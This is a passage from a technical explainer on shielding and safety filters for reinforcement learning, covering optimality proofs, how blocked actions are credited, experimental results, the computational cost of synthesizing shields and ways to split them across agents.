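The best policy behind a shield may earn less than the best policy without one. In the delivery example from the beginning, the short route between two buildings was worth 0.90 on average and the safe detour 0.80. A shield that blocks the short route limits even a perfect learner to 0.80. This loss comes from the safety rule, so any other method that obeyed the rule would have the same loss.

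A shield might also reduce the agent's reward more than the safety rule requires, for instance by disturbing learning. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that this need not happen in the long run. They study safety filters, which work like post-shields but operate directly on the original environment, often with continuous states, instead of on a finite abstraction. Their safe set is the largest set of states in which the agent can stay whatever outcomes of nonzero probability occur, and it corresponds to the winning region of the game. The filter must be as permissive as possible, which means it changes an action only if that action could take the agent out of this set.

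The main step of the proof shows that the best return behind the filter equals the best return of any safe policy. A safe policy never triggers the filter, so it earns the same return with or without it. Conversely, when any policy runs behind the filter, the actions that reach the environment form a safe policy with the same return. So if the agent's learned policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best filtered return, the filtered behaviour is within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe return.

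Oh and colleagues assume that training starts inside the safe set, rewards are bounded and discounted, the environment and the filter do not change, and the filter stays on after training. A shield computed from a coarse abstraction usually fails the permissiveness requirement, and the agent can then learn only the best policy among those the shield permits. The theorem also concerns only the final return, so a filter could satisfy every assumption and still make training slow.

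### Which action gets the credit

With a pre-shield the agent always executes the action it chose, so the ordinary learning rule applies. When a post-shield replaces an action, the agent can always credit the reward to the executed action, which produced it. The designer decides what the agent should learn about the action it originally proposed.

Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to handle a proposed action that the shield replaces: the agent can assign it a punishment or give it the same reward as the executed action. The review by Könighofer and colleagues recommends assigning the reward to the action the shield chose rather than the one the agent proposed, so that replacements don't disrupt the association between actions and rewards. Under this approach, the proposed action gets no update.

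The car game shows the difference. At distance 6 and speed 2, the agent may choose speed 1 or 2. Suppose it proposes speed 3, which the shield always replaces with speed 1. Suppose also that the future reward is worth 5 after speed 1 and 8 after speed 2, and that a punishment subtracts 2 from the reward.

| What happens to the proposal | Value the agent learns for speed 3 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
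| Punishment | 3 | The agent learns to avoid speed 3 |
| Same reward as the executed action | 5 | Speed 3 becomes another name for speed 1 |
| No update | the initial value | The agent learns nothing about speed 3 |

The last rule can trap an agent that starts with optimistic estimates. If the initial value of speed 3 is 10, the agent will always prefer it, because no experience lowers the estimate. The shield brakes every time and the agent collects 5, even if it has learned from an occasional random choice that holding speed 2 would bring 8. Starting with low estimates avoids this.

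None of these rules makes it safe to remove the shield after training. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that punishing unsafe actions does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them. The agent may never have proposed a particular unsafe action in a given state, or a neural network may have estimated its value badly. The punishment can also be too small. If it replaces the step's reward, and every ordinary step has a reward of −1, a punishment of −0.5 makes the unsafe action look better than the safe one.

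If the agent credits its proposed action with the executed action's reward, it has no reason to avoid unsafe proposals. In a state where braking is best, it may learn to propose accelerating, because the shield makes the car brake either way. That policy is optimal while the shield runs, but drives the car over the cliff without it. If the agent makes no update for the blocked proposal, or if a pre-shield is used, its value estimates for blocked actions aren't based on experience of them, so the shield has to stay on in those cases too.

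### Many proposals, one executed action

Replacing unsafe actions causes another difficulty when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or the thrust of a motor. A common rule picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. If the largest safe thrust is 2, proposals of 2.1 and 10 both become 2 and earn the same return, so the agent can't learn from the return that 2.1 was much closer to the safe limit. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect action aliasing.

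How much action aliasing harms learning depends on where the designer puts the safeguard. In the first arrangement, the agent treats the safeguard as part of an unknown environment, as in the convergence argument above. A second network, the critic, estimates returns and has to learn the effect of the safeguard's replacements from experience. In the second arrangement, the safeguard is the last layer of the policy, and the learning algorithm differentiates through it. If the safeguard replaces thrusts of 10 and 9 with the same safe value, changing the proposal from 10 to 9 doesn't change the output, so the part of the gradient that could have moved the proposal towards the safe range is zero. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements have the same optimal values under mild assumptions, but in their experiments action aliasing did more damage in the second.

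A standard remedy subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed action and the executed one, which restores the missing direction. According to Markgraf and colleagues, earlier work found that agents often did better with proportional penalties than with a constant penalty or none. A 2025 study by Bejarano and colleagues confirmed this on real quadrotors. With suitable remedies, the built-in safeguard matched or outperformed the external one across a range of environments.

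These experiments took place outside grid worlds, and their safeguard is closely related to the safety game. It keeps the system inside a robust control invariant set, which a controller can prevent the system from leaving under any disturbance within given bounds. This set is the counterpart of a trap in a game. It may be smaller than the winning region, because engineers often choose a simple convex shape that fits inside that region.

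### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues published their experiments in a 2017 preprint and a 2018 conference paper. Four tasks appear in both, and each version has one task that the other lacks.

| Task | Version | Learning algorithm | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-by-9 grid | both | Q-learning | faster learning, no negative rewards |
| 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent | both | Q-learning | optimal path in only one of four shielded settings |
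| Driving around a block | both | deep Q-network | faster learning, no crashes |
| Water tank | both | Q-learning and SARSA | optimal policy reached sooner |
| *Seaquest* | preprint | deep Q-learning | score unchanged, no violations |
| Pacman | conference | approximate Q-learning | game cleared from the first episode |

In the grids, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. It received a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for hitting a wall or the opponent. On the smaller grid, Alshiekh and colleagues also tried an unshielded agent with a much larger penalty for accidents. It never matched the highest reward of the other two agents, which suggests that a larger penalty is a poor substitute for a shield on that grid.

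The car earned a reward for each step clockwise around the block and had to start again after a crash. Without a shield, its reward rose over 150 episodes, but it was still crashing at the end. In the tank, where energy use had several local minima, agents with and without a shield all found an optimal policy. Those with a shield did so much faster, both with Q-learning and with SARSA, a variant that evaluates the policy the agent is following.

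In *Seaquest*, the submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but was not allowed to surface if it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The shield enforced both rules without changing the agent's score. Pacman had to visit every field of an 18-by-5 maze without meeting a ghost, and the agent had little left to learn once the shield kept Pacman away from the ghost.

The two versions also differ in their conclusions. In the preprint, Alshiekh and colleagues report that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and that learning improved in most cases. In the conference paper, they report an improvement in every task. The conclusion changed because they replaced *Seaquest*, the task with no improvement, with Pacman, the task with the most dramatic one. The conference paper alone therefore gives too favourable a picture.

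The shielded agents also had an advantage unrelated to safety. When the shield rejects a proposal, the agent can update its estimates for both the proposal and the executed action in the same step. With a ranking of three proposals, it can make up to four updates, while an ordinary Q-learning agent makes one. Some of the faster learning in the grids may come from these extra updates. Neither version reports how many times the runs were repeated, so it is also hard to tell how much of each difference was due to chance.

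### Recent experiments

Newer studies use stronger algorithms and average over several runs. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages on a grid with buildings and a second drone, which their model assumes is trying to collide with the first. The agent earned a reward at the target, lost reward for a collision and lost a little for every step. It learned with a version of proximal policy optimisation that accepts the pre-shield's list of actions. This algorithm improves a neural-network policy in small, limited updates.

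Over five runs of about 120,000 steps, the shielded drone never broke the safety rule and converged much faster than the unshielded one. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar reward. Könighofer and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, in which the hard part is avoiding the second drone.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar experiment with a starker result. An agent had to reach a goal while an adversary patrolled the grid. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for each step. The adversary followed a fixed route, but the shield had to keep the agent safe against any move the adversary could make. In results averaged over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the adversary. The unshielded agent never found an effective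 way to avoid the adversary. Its reward stayed low, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily throughout training.

In the paper's other world, the one with lava, the agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but kept having accidents. On the slippery tiles, the agent slips north or south with probability 0.1, depending on the tilt of the tile. The shields allowed a small risk, 0.01 in one setting and 0.001 in the other. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell only a few times, so the main benefit was fewer accidents.

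Oh and colleagues tested their filter theory on Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots carry out tasks among hazards. They observed no violations during training, and the trained agents performed as well as or better than agents without a filter. Such results are still uncommon outside grid worlds. Könighofer and colleagues describe the applications to robotics and autonomous driving as first steps, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* attributes the slow uptake to the lack of convenient software and the effort of building models.

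### Why a shield can speed up learning

An accident often ends an episode, so an agent that has many accidents seldom gets far enough to find the reward. Suppose the goal is 50 steps away and an untrained agent has a 5% chance of a fatal mistake at each step. It survives all 50 steps in only about 8% of attempts ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$), and even then it may not have gone the right way. A shield prevents these mistakes, so every attempt can continue. Könighofer and colleagues therefore expect shields to speed up learning most when rewards are sparse.

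The Pacman, drone and patrolling-adversary tasks support this explanation best. In each, a moving opponent causes most of the difficulty, and the shield removes that difficulty. *Seaquest* also fits, because its two rules cover only a small part of what a player must do to score.

These comparisons somewhat favour the shielded agents, however. Engineers computed each shield from a model of the environment, so the shielded agent benefits from knowledge that the unshielded agent has to acquire by trial and error. The time needed to compute the shield is also not counted as training time. A stronger baseline would use the same model to plan its moves or to practise in simulation, but none of these experiments with opponents includes one. The experiments show that a model used as a shield greatly helps a learner that otherwise has no model, but whether a shield is the best use of the model for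 fast learning remains open.

### Why a shield can slow learning down

Könighofer and colleagues also give reasons to expect the opposite effect. Visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task and generalise, and a restrictive shield may keep it from exploring thoroughly enough to find the best policy. Evidence for the first reason is thin, since no experiment described here isolates it. The second has more support from the review's other drone experiment, where a shield that tolerated no risk forced the agent to take the longest route and lowered its final reward.

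The results on the 15-by-9 grid show that the way a shield replaces actions also matters. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields that accepted one proposal or a ranking of three, each with and without punishment for unsafe proposals. Only the agent with three proposals and no punishment found the optimal path. The other three shielded agents and the unshielded agent settled on worse paths. When an agent proposes only one action and the shield rejects it, the shield chooses the replacement without regard to the task. The paper does not explain the effect of punishment, which is more surprising because the optimal path needs no unsafe proposals and so should never incur punishment.

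A poor replacement rule can leave an agent permanently stuck. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents without a shield on small grids and then changed the grids before deployment. They assumed that the safe actions were already known instead of solving a game to find them. Their baseline shield replaced every unsafe action with "stop". In one grid, new obstacles lay across the learned path. The agent walked up to them and stood still forever, because its fixed policy kept choosing the same unsafe action in the same state and the shield replaced it with "stop" each time.

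In the other grid, a gate on the learned path stayed closed until the third step. The same shield made the agent wait at the gate and walk through as soon as it opened, which happened to be optimal. If the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later, a detour would have been faster.

An agent that kept learning could escape from the obstacles if each blocked proposal were updated with the reward of the action executed instead. Each step had a reward of −1, so every blocked attempt would lower the estimated value of walking into the obstacle until another direction had a higher estimate. Without this update, the estimate would never fall.

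Jin and colleagues propose a quicker alternative. Their shield checks whether the agent's policy is safe for the next $N$ steps. If it is not, the program copies the $Q$ values of the nearby states and updates the copy in a simulation with the shield active. The agent then acts on the updated copy. With $N = 1$, it reached the goal in both grids without retraining, on paths about 6% longer than the shortest ones. In the grid with the new obstacles, looking two steps ahead instead of one reduced the excess length from 6.2% to 4.6% but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

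## What synthesis costs

Computing a shield can take anywhere from under a second to far longer than anyone could wait. The difficulty usually comes from the size of the graph rather than from solving the game itself. A short model or rule can expand into an enormous graph, all of which the solver has to process.

### Solving a game that is already written out

Könighofer and colleagues note that a program can find the dangerous states in time linear in the size of the graph, which is $n + m$ for $n$ states and $m$ edges. The solver with counters achieves this because it follows each edge backwards at most once.

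Re-examining the whole graph in every round can take much longer than using counters. Suppose the car without brakes may start up to 1,000 units from the cliff. The simple algorithm needs about 1,000 rounds and checks about 1,000 edges in each, for a total of about a million checks. The version with counters follows each edge once.

The memory needed is also proportional to $n + m$. The solver stores a mark for every state, a counter for every state of the agent, and a list of the edges leading into each state, which it uses to work backwards. The edge lists usually take up most of the space. The solver can avoid storing them by computing incoming edges from the rules of movement as needed, but this requires more computation.

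### How a short description becomes a large graph

Suppose an agent and three other movers share a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each can be in any of the 100 cells, so the game has $100^4 = 10^8$ states. Each has four moves (a move into a wall leaves it where it is), so every state has $4^4 = 256$ joint moves and the graph has about $2.6 \times 10^{10}$ edges. At 4 bytes per edge, the edge lists take up about 100 gigabytes. A program that processes 100 million edges per second would process them all in a little over four minutes.

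One more mover multiplies the number of states by 100 and the number of edges by 400. The same program would then take more than a day to run, and the edge lists would take up more than 40 terabytes. The description of the game hardly changes, since the only edit is to the number of other movers, from three to four.

Researchers make this precise by describing games as circuits. A latch stores one bit, and logic gates compute the next value of every latch from the current values and the two players' moves. In *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015), each combination of latch values is a state of the safety game, so a circuit with $L$ latches has $2^L$ states. Four latches are enough for each grid coordinate, so 32 are enough for four movers.

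The complexity of solving a safety game depends on how the game is given as input. *AbsSynthe* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) recalls that the problem takes linear time in the size of the graph but is complete for EXP when the input is a circuit. EXP is the class of problems solvable in time exponential in the length of the input, and a complete problem is one of the hardest in the class. Some problems in EXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no solver can run in polynomial time on every circuit. Describing the moves by Boolean formulas instead does not help, because a formula is a simple kind of circuit.

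This is a statement about the worst case. It leaves room for solvers that are fast on many of the circuits engineers actually write.

### When the rule is expensive

The safety rule can also enlarge the game. Each game state includes a rule state, so a rule automaton with 1,000 states can make the game 1,000 times as large as the model.

Many rules add almost no computation to synthesis. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that if a rule concerns only the present moment, such as "never hit a wall", the game is no larger than the abstraction, apart from sink states. The water tank's valve rule needs only six safe states, and it would need $2k$ safe states if each setting had to last $k$ seconds instead of three.

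In general, though, the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, a bound that goes back to the 2001 paper by Kupferman and Vardi, *Model Checking of Safety Properties*. One way to state it is that a safety formula with $n$ subformulas has a deterministic safety automaton with at most

$$
2^{2^n}
$$

states. Each exponential comes from a separate step of the construction. At any moment, each subformula will turn out to be either true or false of the rest of the run, which gives at most $2^n$ possible guesses about the future. A deterministic automaton cannot pick one guess and hope that it is right, so it tracks the set of all guesses that still fit the run and that some continuation could fulfil. A collection of $2^n$ guesses has $2^{2^n}$ subsets, and each may need its own state. When the set becomes empty, no continuation can satisfy the formula, and the automaton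 enters its error state.

A rule with a delayed response already shows exponential growth. Suppose that a lamp must be lit exactly $k$ steps after every alarm:

$$
G(\text{alarm} \rightarrow X^k\,\text{lamp}),
$$

where $X^k$ stands for $k$ copies of $X$. The automaton has to record at which of the last $k$ steps an alarm sounded. Two histories that differ at any of these steps need different states, because an unlit lamp at the right moment would break the rule after one history but not after the other. The automaton therefore needs $2^k$ safe states.

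Doubly exponential growth takes a more elaborate rule. Suppose a drone transmits on a radio channel whose number has $k$ bits, $c_1, \dots, c_k$, and may change channel at every step. It lands once and must do so on a channel it has not used before. The formula for this rule is

$$
G\Big(\text{land} \vee \bigvee_{i=1}^{k}\big[(c_i \wedge G(\text{land} \rightarrow \neg c_i)) \vee (\neg c_i \wedge G(\text{land} \rightarrow c_i))\big]\Big).
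$$

The specification requires that at every step before the landing, at least one bit of the current channel differs from the same bit at the landing. Its length grows linearly in $k$. But the automaton has to record which of the $2^k$ channels the drone has used so far, and there are $2^{2^k}$ possible sets of used channels. Any two of these sets need different states, because some channel is still allowed under one and forbidden under the other.

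| $k$ | Safe states for the lamp rule | Safe states for the landing rule (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

A better translation cannot avoid this growth in general. According to *The Reactive Synthesis Competition* (2016), synthesis from formulas in linear temporal logic is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Some restricted languages, including GR(1), reduce this to a single exponential. When designing a shield, it helps to check what the automaton has to store. A rule with a timer or a short count takes little computation, but one that refers back to an arbitrary set of past events may be unusable.

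### Computing with sets instead of states

A symbolic solver encodes each state as a string of bits and represents a set of states by a formula that is true for exactly those states, rather than listing them one by one. It usually stores this formula as a binary decision diagram (BDD). To check whether a state is in the set, a program starts at the top of the diagram, tests one bit at each node and follows the matching branch until it reaches "yes" or "no". The diagram stores identical parts only once and omits tests that don't affect the result, so a set with a regular structure can have a very small diagram.

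On the 10-by-10 grid, for instance, two given movers share a cell in a million of the $10^8$ states. A diagram can describe these states by comparing eight pairs of bits. If it tests the two bits of each pair consecutively, it needs 24 nodes. If it tests all eight bits of one mover before any bit of the other, it has to distinguish 256 possible values of the first eight bits and needs 765 nodes. The order of the tests can therefore determine whether a diagram fits in memory, and solvers spend part of their running time searching for a good order.

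Computing the controllable predecessor of a set $S$ becomes an operation on formulas. Let $x$ be the bits of the current state, $u$ the bits of the environment's move and $c$ those of the agent's, and let $f_j(x,u,c)$ be the next value of bit $j$. If the environment moves first, then

$$
\mathrm{CPre}(S)(x) = \forall u\ \exists c:\ S\big(f_1(x,u,c), \dots, f_L(x,u,c)\big).
$$

The solver takes the formula for $S$ and replaces each bit with the formula for its next value. It then removes the move bits one at a time, setting each bit to 0 in one copy of the formula and to 1 in another. It joins the two copies with "or" if the quantifier is "there exists" and with "and" if it is "for all". If the agent moves first, the two quantifiers change places.

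On the two-lane road, one bit is enough for each player's lane, $u$ for the obstacle and $c$ for the car. The car crashes if it is in the obstacle's lane ($u = c$), so after the replacement the safety formula is $u \neq c$. If the environment moves first, the solver removes $c$ and gets "$u \neq 0$ or $u \neq 1$", which is always true, so the agent wins. If the agent moves first, the solver removes $u$ and gets "$0 \neq c$ and $1 \neq c$", which is never true, so the agent loses.

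The solver repeats this step, keeping only safe states, until the set stops changing. It can detect that immediately because each set has exactly one reduced diagram for a fixed order of tests.

The running time depends on the size of the diagrams and the number of rounds, and either can make it impractically long. Combining two diagrams takes time up to the product of their sizes, so removing a single bit can, at worst, square the size of a diagram. Some sets have no small diagram in any order of the bits; the standard examples involve the product of two stored numbers. The brakeless car has small diagrams but requires many rounds. If its distance from the cliff is a 30-bit number, every set in the computation has the form "farther than $i$ units" and a diagram of at most 30 nodes, but the solver takes about a billion rounds.

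Brenguier and colleagues compared two ways of computing the predecessor step. One first builds a single large diagram that relates every state and pair of moves to the next state. The other skips the diagram and replaces the bits directly, as described above, which was usually much faster. Their 2014 solver could already handle circuits with several tens of latches and a few hundred gates. A circuit with 30 latches has about a billion states, so the game would be awkward to write out edge by edge.

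### Results from the solver competition

The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP) has compared such solvers on shared benchmarks since 2014. In the safety track, a solver receives a circuit with a single error output and must decide whether some controller can keep that output at 0 forever. In a further round, it must produce the controller, also as a circuit. The organisers then check each controller with a separate program.

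*The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)* (2019) reports that SafetySynth and AbsSynthe, which both use decision diagrams, competed for the largest number of solved benchmarks. Demiurge, which uses satisfiability solvers instead, won the quality ranking, which rewards small circuits. It also solved a very large number of benchmarks that no other program solved. Decision diagrams are therefore a good first choice, but another method may solve a game that they cannot. The ranking somewhat overstates the performance of all the programs, because this round included only benchmarks that at least one entrant had already solved in the decision round.

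*The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2022), which covers the editions from 2018 to 2021, finds that more programs solved more benchmarks every year. The benchmark collection also grew, so the larger totals do not measure progress on a fixed set of problems.

The competition provides only indirect evidence about shield synthesis. Many of its benchmarks come from hardware design, such as arbiters that share a resource among several clients, rather than from environments in which an agent learns. A competing solver also needs to find only one winning strategy. A shield with minimal interference needs the whole winning region, so a solver that stops as soon as it finds a safe controller has not computed everything the shield needs.

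### Measured times for shields

The first shields for learning agents took very little time to compute. On a desktop computer, Alshiekh and colleagues needed 0.6 seconds for the 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent and 2 seconds for the smaller 9-by-9 grid, where the rule also limited how long the robot could stay on a bomb. The shields for the car driving around a block took 2 seconds each, and the one for the water tank took less than a second. Solving a game like the tank's, with 602 states, takes only a few thousand operations, so these times are probably mostly overhead and little help in predicting how long larger games would take.

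The simulated intersection studied by Cano Córdoba and colleagues in 2023 is a better test. Each of the two cars has 51 possible distances from the crossing and 21 possible speeds. That makes 1,071 combinations per car and $1{,}071^2$ states in the game, or about 1.15 million. Synthesis took 13 seconds for a shield that handles sensor reports that arrive one step late, 48 for two steps and 167 for three. A second game, with a car and a pedestrian, took 0.8 seconds without delay and 9, 34 and 119 seconds with delays of one, two and three steps.

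From one step of delay onwards, each further step multiplied the time by about 3.5. This is close to the number of actions available to the car, three, and the delayed game has to distinguish the sequences of actions taken since the last report. The growth is far slower than in the worst case, where the time grows as $|S|^k$ for $|S|$ states and a delay of $k$ steps. With 1.15 million states and three steps, that would be more than $10^{18}$ operations. The program avoids most of them by solving the game for a short delay first and discarding the states from which the agent already loses before trying a longer delay.

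The same model leaves little room for more detail. Recording distances in steps of one metre instead of two would roughly quadruple the number of states. Adding a third car while keeping the two-metre steps would multiply the number by 1,071, to about 1.2 billion.

### Where "billions of states" comes from

Könighofer and colleagues say in their review that state-of-the-art shielding can handle environments with "billions of states". They cite *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), in which Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues shielded a forklift in a simulated warehouse and an agent playing Pac-Man.

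The largest figures there come from Pac-Man. A full model of one maze, including which dots remain, has roughly $10^{50}$ states. The dots do not matter for safety, and a model of the positions alone has roughly $10^{12}$ states. The environment is therefore even larger than the review suggests, but no program ever solved a model of that size.

Jansen and colleagues instead took each situation in which Pac-Man has to choose a move and built only the part of the model that the game could reach from there within ten steps. They treated each ghost separately. A program called Storm then computed the lowest probability of being caught within those ten steps after each move. They say the resulting pieces have roughly a million states.

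| Maze | Ghosts | Separate computations | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 10 minutes |
| 17 by 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 18 minutes |
| 17 by 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 1 hour |
| 27 by 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 5.5 hours |

These times are for a single processor core, and the work is easy to split across several. In the largest maze, a computation took 0.07 seconds on average, which suggests that most of the pieces had far fewer than a million states.

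This calculation differed from solving a safety game, which assumes an opponent that makes the worst possible move. Here the ghosts moved at random according to a model learned from observation, and the result covered only ten steps. With three or four ghosts, ten steps were too few to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. In the largest maze, Pac-Man never won a game during training, with or without the shield, though the shield raised its average score from about −129 to 340.

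The review's claim is therefore a fair description of the environments but misleading about safety games. The number of states is a poor measure of difficulty anyway. A circuit with 40 latches also has about $10^{12}$ states, and whether a symbolic solver can handle it depends on how regular its winning region is.

### The cost at each step

Engineers synthesize the shield once, before training. While the agent runs, the shield only looks up the current state, which takes the same time however long synthesis took. A shield that replans during operation, such as Jin and colleagues', is much slower.

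The size of the table can become a problem. For four movers on the 10-by-10 grid, storing one bit for each state and action takes 50 megabytes. For the intersection without delay, the list depends on the state and the other car's latest move, and storing one bit for each of the agent's three actions takes about 1.3 megabytes. A delay of three steps could multiply this by 27, because the list then also depends on the agent's last three actions.

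A decision diagram can replace a table that is too large. To check whether a state of the grid game is in the winning region, the shield follows one path through the diagram and tests at most 32 bits. If the agent moves first, the other movers have 64 possible replies to each of its four actions, so checking every outcome takes at most about 8,000 bit tests. A processor can do this in about a millisecond or less.

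Geeraerts and colleagues point out that a complete table is impractical for many games with short descriptions, so they look for strategies that take less space to store. In their variant of Nim with eight balls, the right move depends only on the remainder when the number of balls in the urn is divided by 3, so storing two positions is enough to cover all five winning positions where it is the agent's turn. Finding the smallest table that guarantees a win is NP-complete in general, even when the whole graph is available, so a fast method for all games is unlikely to exist.

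A shield must also cover more states than a controller that follows one fixed strategy. Such a controller never visits most of the winning region and needs no entries for the rest. A learning agent may take any action its shield permits, so the shield needs an entry for every state that any sequence of safe actions can reach.

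## Ways to make synthesis cheaper

Engineers can avoid solving the whole game by leaving features out of it, splitting it into smaller games, solving small parts of it while the agent runs, or using the result for one state to determine the results for others. Some of these methods only make the shield less permissive, so it blocks more actions than necessary, while others weaken the safety guarantee.

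### Leaving features out

Each yes-or-no feature that an engineer removes from the model halves the number of states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* credits this step with making synthesis tractable. Each state of the smaller game then represents all the original states that agree on the remaining features.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) gives conditions under which the small game still yields a safe shield. If an action can lead from some full state represented by $o$ to some full state represented by $o'$, the same action must be able to lead from $o$ to $o'$ in the small game. A small state may count as safe only if every full state it represents is safe. Every unsafe run of the full game then has a counterpart in the small game that reaches an unsafe state, and a winning strategy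 for the small game prevents such runs.

The condition on safe states is easy to overlook. Suppose two switches must never both be on, and an engineer builds a separate shield for each switch that tracks only that switch. For the first shield, "first switch on" covers both a safe state, where the second switch is off, and an unsafe one, where it is on. If this counts as safe, and likewise for the second switch, each shield allows its switch to be on, and both can end up on. If it counts as unsafe, both switches stay off forever, which is safe but rules out the harmless states with one switch on.

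How much permissiveness the shield loses depends on the feature. Suppose the model of the car near the cliff also recorded the car's colour and whether the road was icy or permanently dry.

| Feature left out | Effect on the game | Effect on the winning region |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | none | unchanged |
| Dry or icy road | the car may slip on dry roads too | loses $(2,2)$, $(4,3)$ and $(5,3)$ on dry roads |
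| Speed | the car may have any speed at every step | empty |

If the model omits the car's speed, the environment can choose speed 3 at every step. The car can then travel up to 3 units per step even while braking, so it can eventually go over the edge from any starting distance. Omitting a feature doesn't change which states are winning if the remaining features determine whether a state is safe and, for each action, which of their values can come next.

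### Dividing the map among shields

A single, central shield for several robots has to track all their positions. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues built central shields that change as few robots' actions as possible when a joint action is unsafe. On their grid maps, synthesis failed for more than two robots.

Factored shields each cover one part of the map and supervise only the robots there. In a corridor with six cells, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6. A robot can move from cell 4 to cell 3 only if the second shield allows it to leave and the first allows it to enter. If the first shield blocks the move because another robot is in cell 3, the robot stays in cell 4.

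The saving grows with the size of the map. Four robots on a 10-by-10 grid have 100 million combinations of positions. A shield for a 5-by-5 block only has to distinguish 25 cells and "outside" for each robot, which gives $26^4$, or about 457,000 combinations. A larger map needs more blocks of the same size. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested two simulated tasks with four robots, which were too many for a central shield. With shields, they recorded no collisions in 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, they recorded about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. Every shield in their experiments took less than two minutes to synthesize.

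The guarantee still holds after the division if there is a default action, here "stay", that is safe whenever a shield refuses a request. A car at speed 3 has no such action. Each shield's rules must also account for the possibility that a neighbouring shield refuses a request. While one robot is trying to leave cell 4 for cell 3, a second robot may not move from cell 5 into cell 4, although a central shield could let both move at once.

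These delays slowed the robots a little. On all four maps with two robots, they needed more steps on average with factored shields than with a central one, for example 14.0 instead of 12.0 on one map. Brorholt and colleagues add that the method saves little computation if many agents interact, because a block with many agents is itself a large game. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also had to choose the blocks by hand.

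### Shields that rely on one another

Factored shields have to exchange messages while the robots move. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by giving each agent its own shield, computed from only the variables that the agent can observe.

The main example is a line of ten cars, numbered from back to front. Agents drive the first nine, and the environment drives the car at the front. Every second, each agent accelerates or brakes at 2 metres per second squared, or holds its speed. The gaps between cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. Two cars that collide stop and can no longer be controlled.

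Without further assumptions, no separate shield exists for a car in the middle, because the car behind may hit it, after which it cannot control the gap in front. If the shield may assume that this collision never happens, the remaining task is easy.

Such assumptions are dangerous if they are circular. Suppose two cars approach a crossing, and each car's game excludes every move by the other car that would cause a collision. Neither shield then has to make its car brake, so both cars may drive on and collide.

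To prevent this, Brorholt and colleagues put the agents in an order and allow each one to rely only on those before it. Let $\varphi_i$ be the set of states that agent $i$ promises to stay in. The engineer has to establish

$$
\langle \varphi_1 \cap \dots \cap \varphi_{i-1} \rangle\ \ \text{agent } i\ \ \langle \varphi_i \rangle
\qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n,
$$

where the left bracket contains what the shield may assume and the right bracket what it must guarantee. The first agent may assume nothing. In the line of cars this is the rearmost car, whose shield has to control the gap in front whatever the next car does. Its promise therefore holds unconditionally, which makes the second shield's assumption true, and so on to the front.

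Synthesizing separate shields takes much less time than synthesizing a central one. With a maximum gap of 200 metres, Brorholt and colleagues stopped the synthesis of a central shield for only three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. A shield for one car took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use copies of it because they face the same game. With the maximum gap lowered to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate ones took 3 seconds.

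Separate shields are again less permissive than a central one. A central shield can allow risky actions that are safe in combination, whereas the responsibilities of separate shields must be fixed in advance. In a second example, ten chemical units feed one another, and only the last two, which supply the consumers, must never run empty. One of these two cannot meet demand without deliveries from the other units, so the engineers imposed a stricter rule that no unit may run empty. Synthesis took less than a second, but someone first had to find suitable promises, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art".

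### When separate shields clash

In the line of cars, each shield restricts a different car, so each car can obey its own shield whatever the others do. Shields can conflict when they restrict the same agent.

Suppose a car in the middle lane of a three-lane road is about to pass two trucks. Truck A is in the right lane and truck B is in the left lane, and each may move into the middle. The car has to choose its lane first. An engineer has computed one shield for each truck.

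| Car's choice | Shield for truck A | Shield for truck B |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane | allowed | blocked |
| Middle lane | blocked | blocked |
| Right lane | blocked | allowed |

Each shield leaves the car one safe lane, but no lane satisfies both shields. Each shield is correct on its own, since the car could avoid either truck alone. A shield for the game with both trucks would have made the car slow down earlier.

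Let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be the winning regions for the two separate games, both extended to the states of the joint game. A strategy that avoids both trucks also avoids each one, so the joint winning region $W$ satisfies

$$
W \subseteq W_A \cap W_B.
$$

The two sides can differ, as in the truck example. An engineer can still use the separate solutions by starting the joint computation from $W_A \cap W_B$ instead of from all safe states. This gives the exact winning region and can save work, but it saves little if the small games rule out few states, and the joint game may still be too large.

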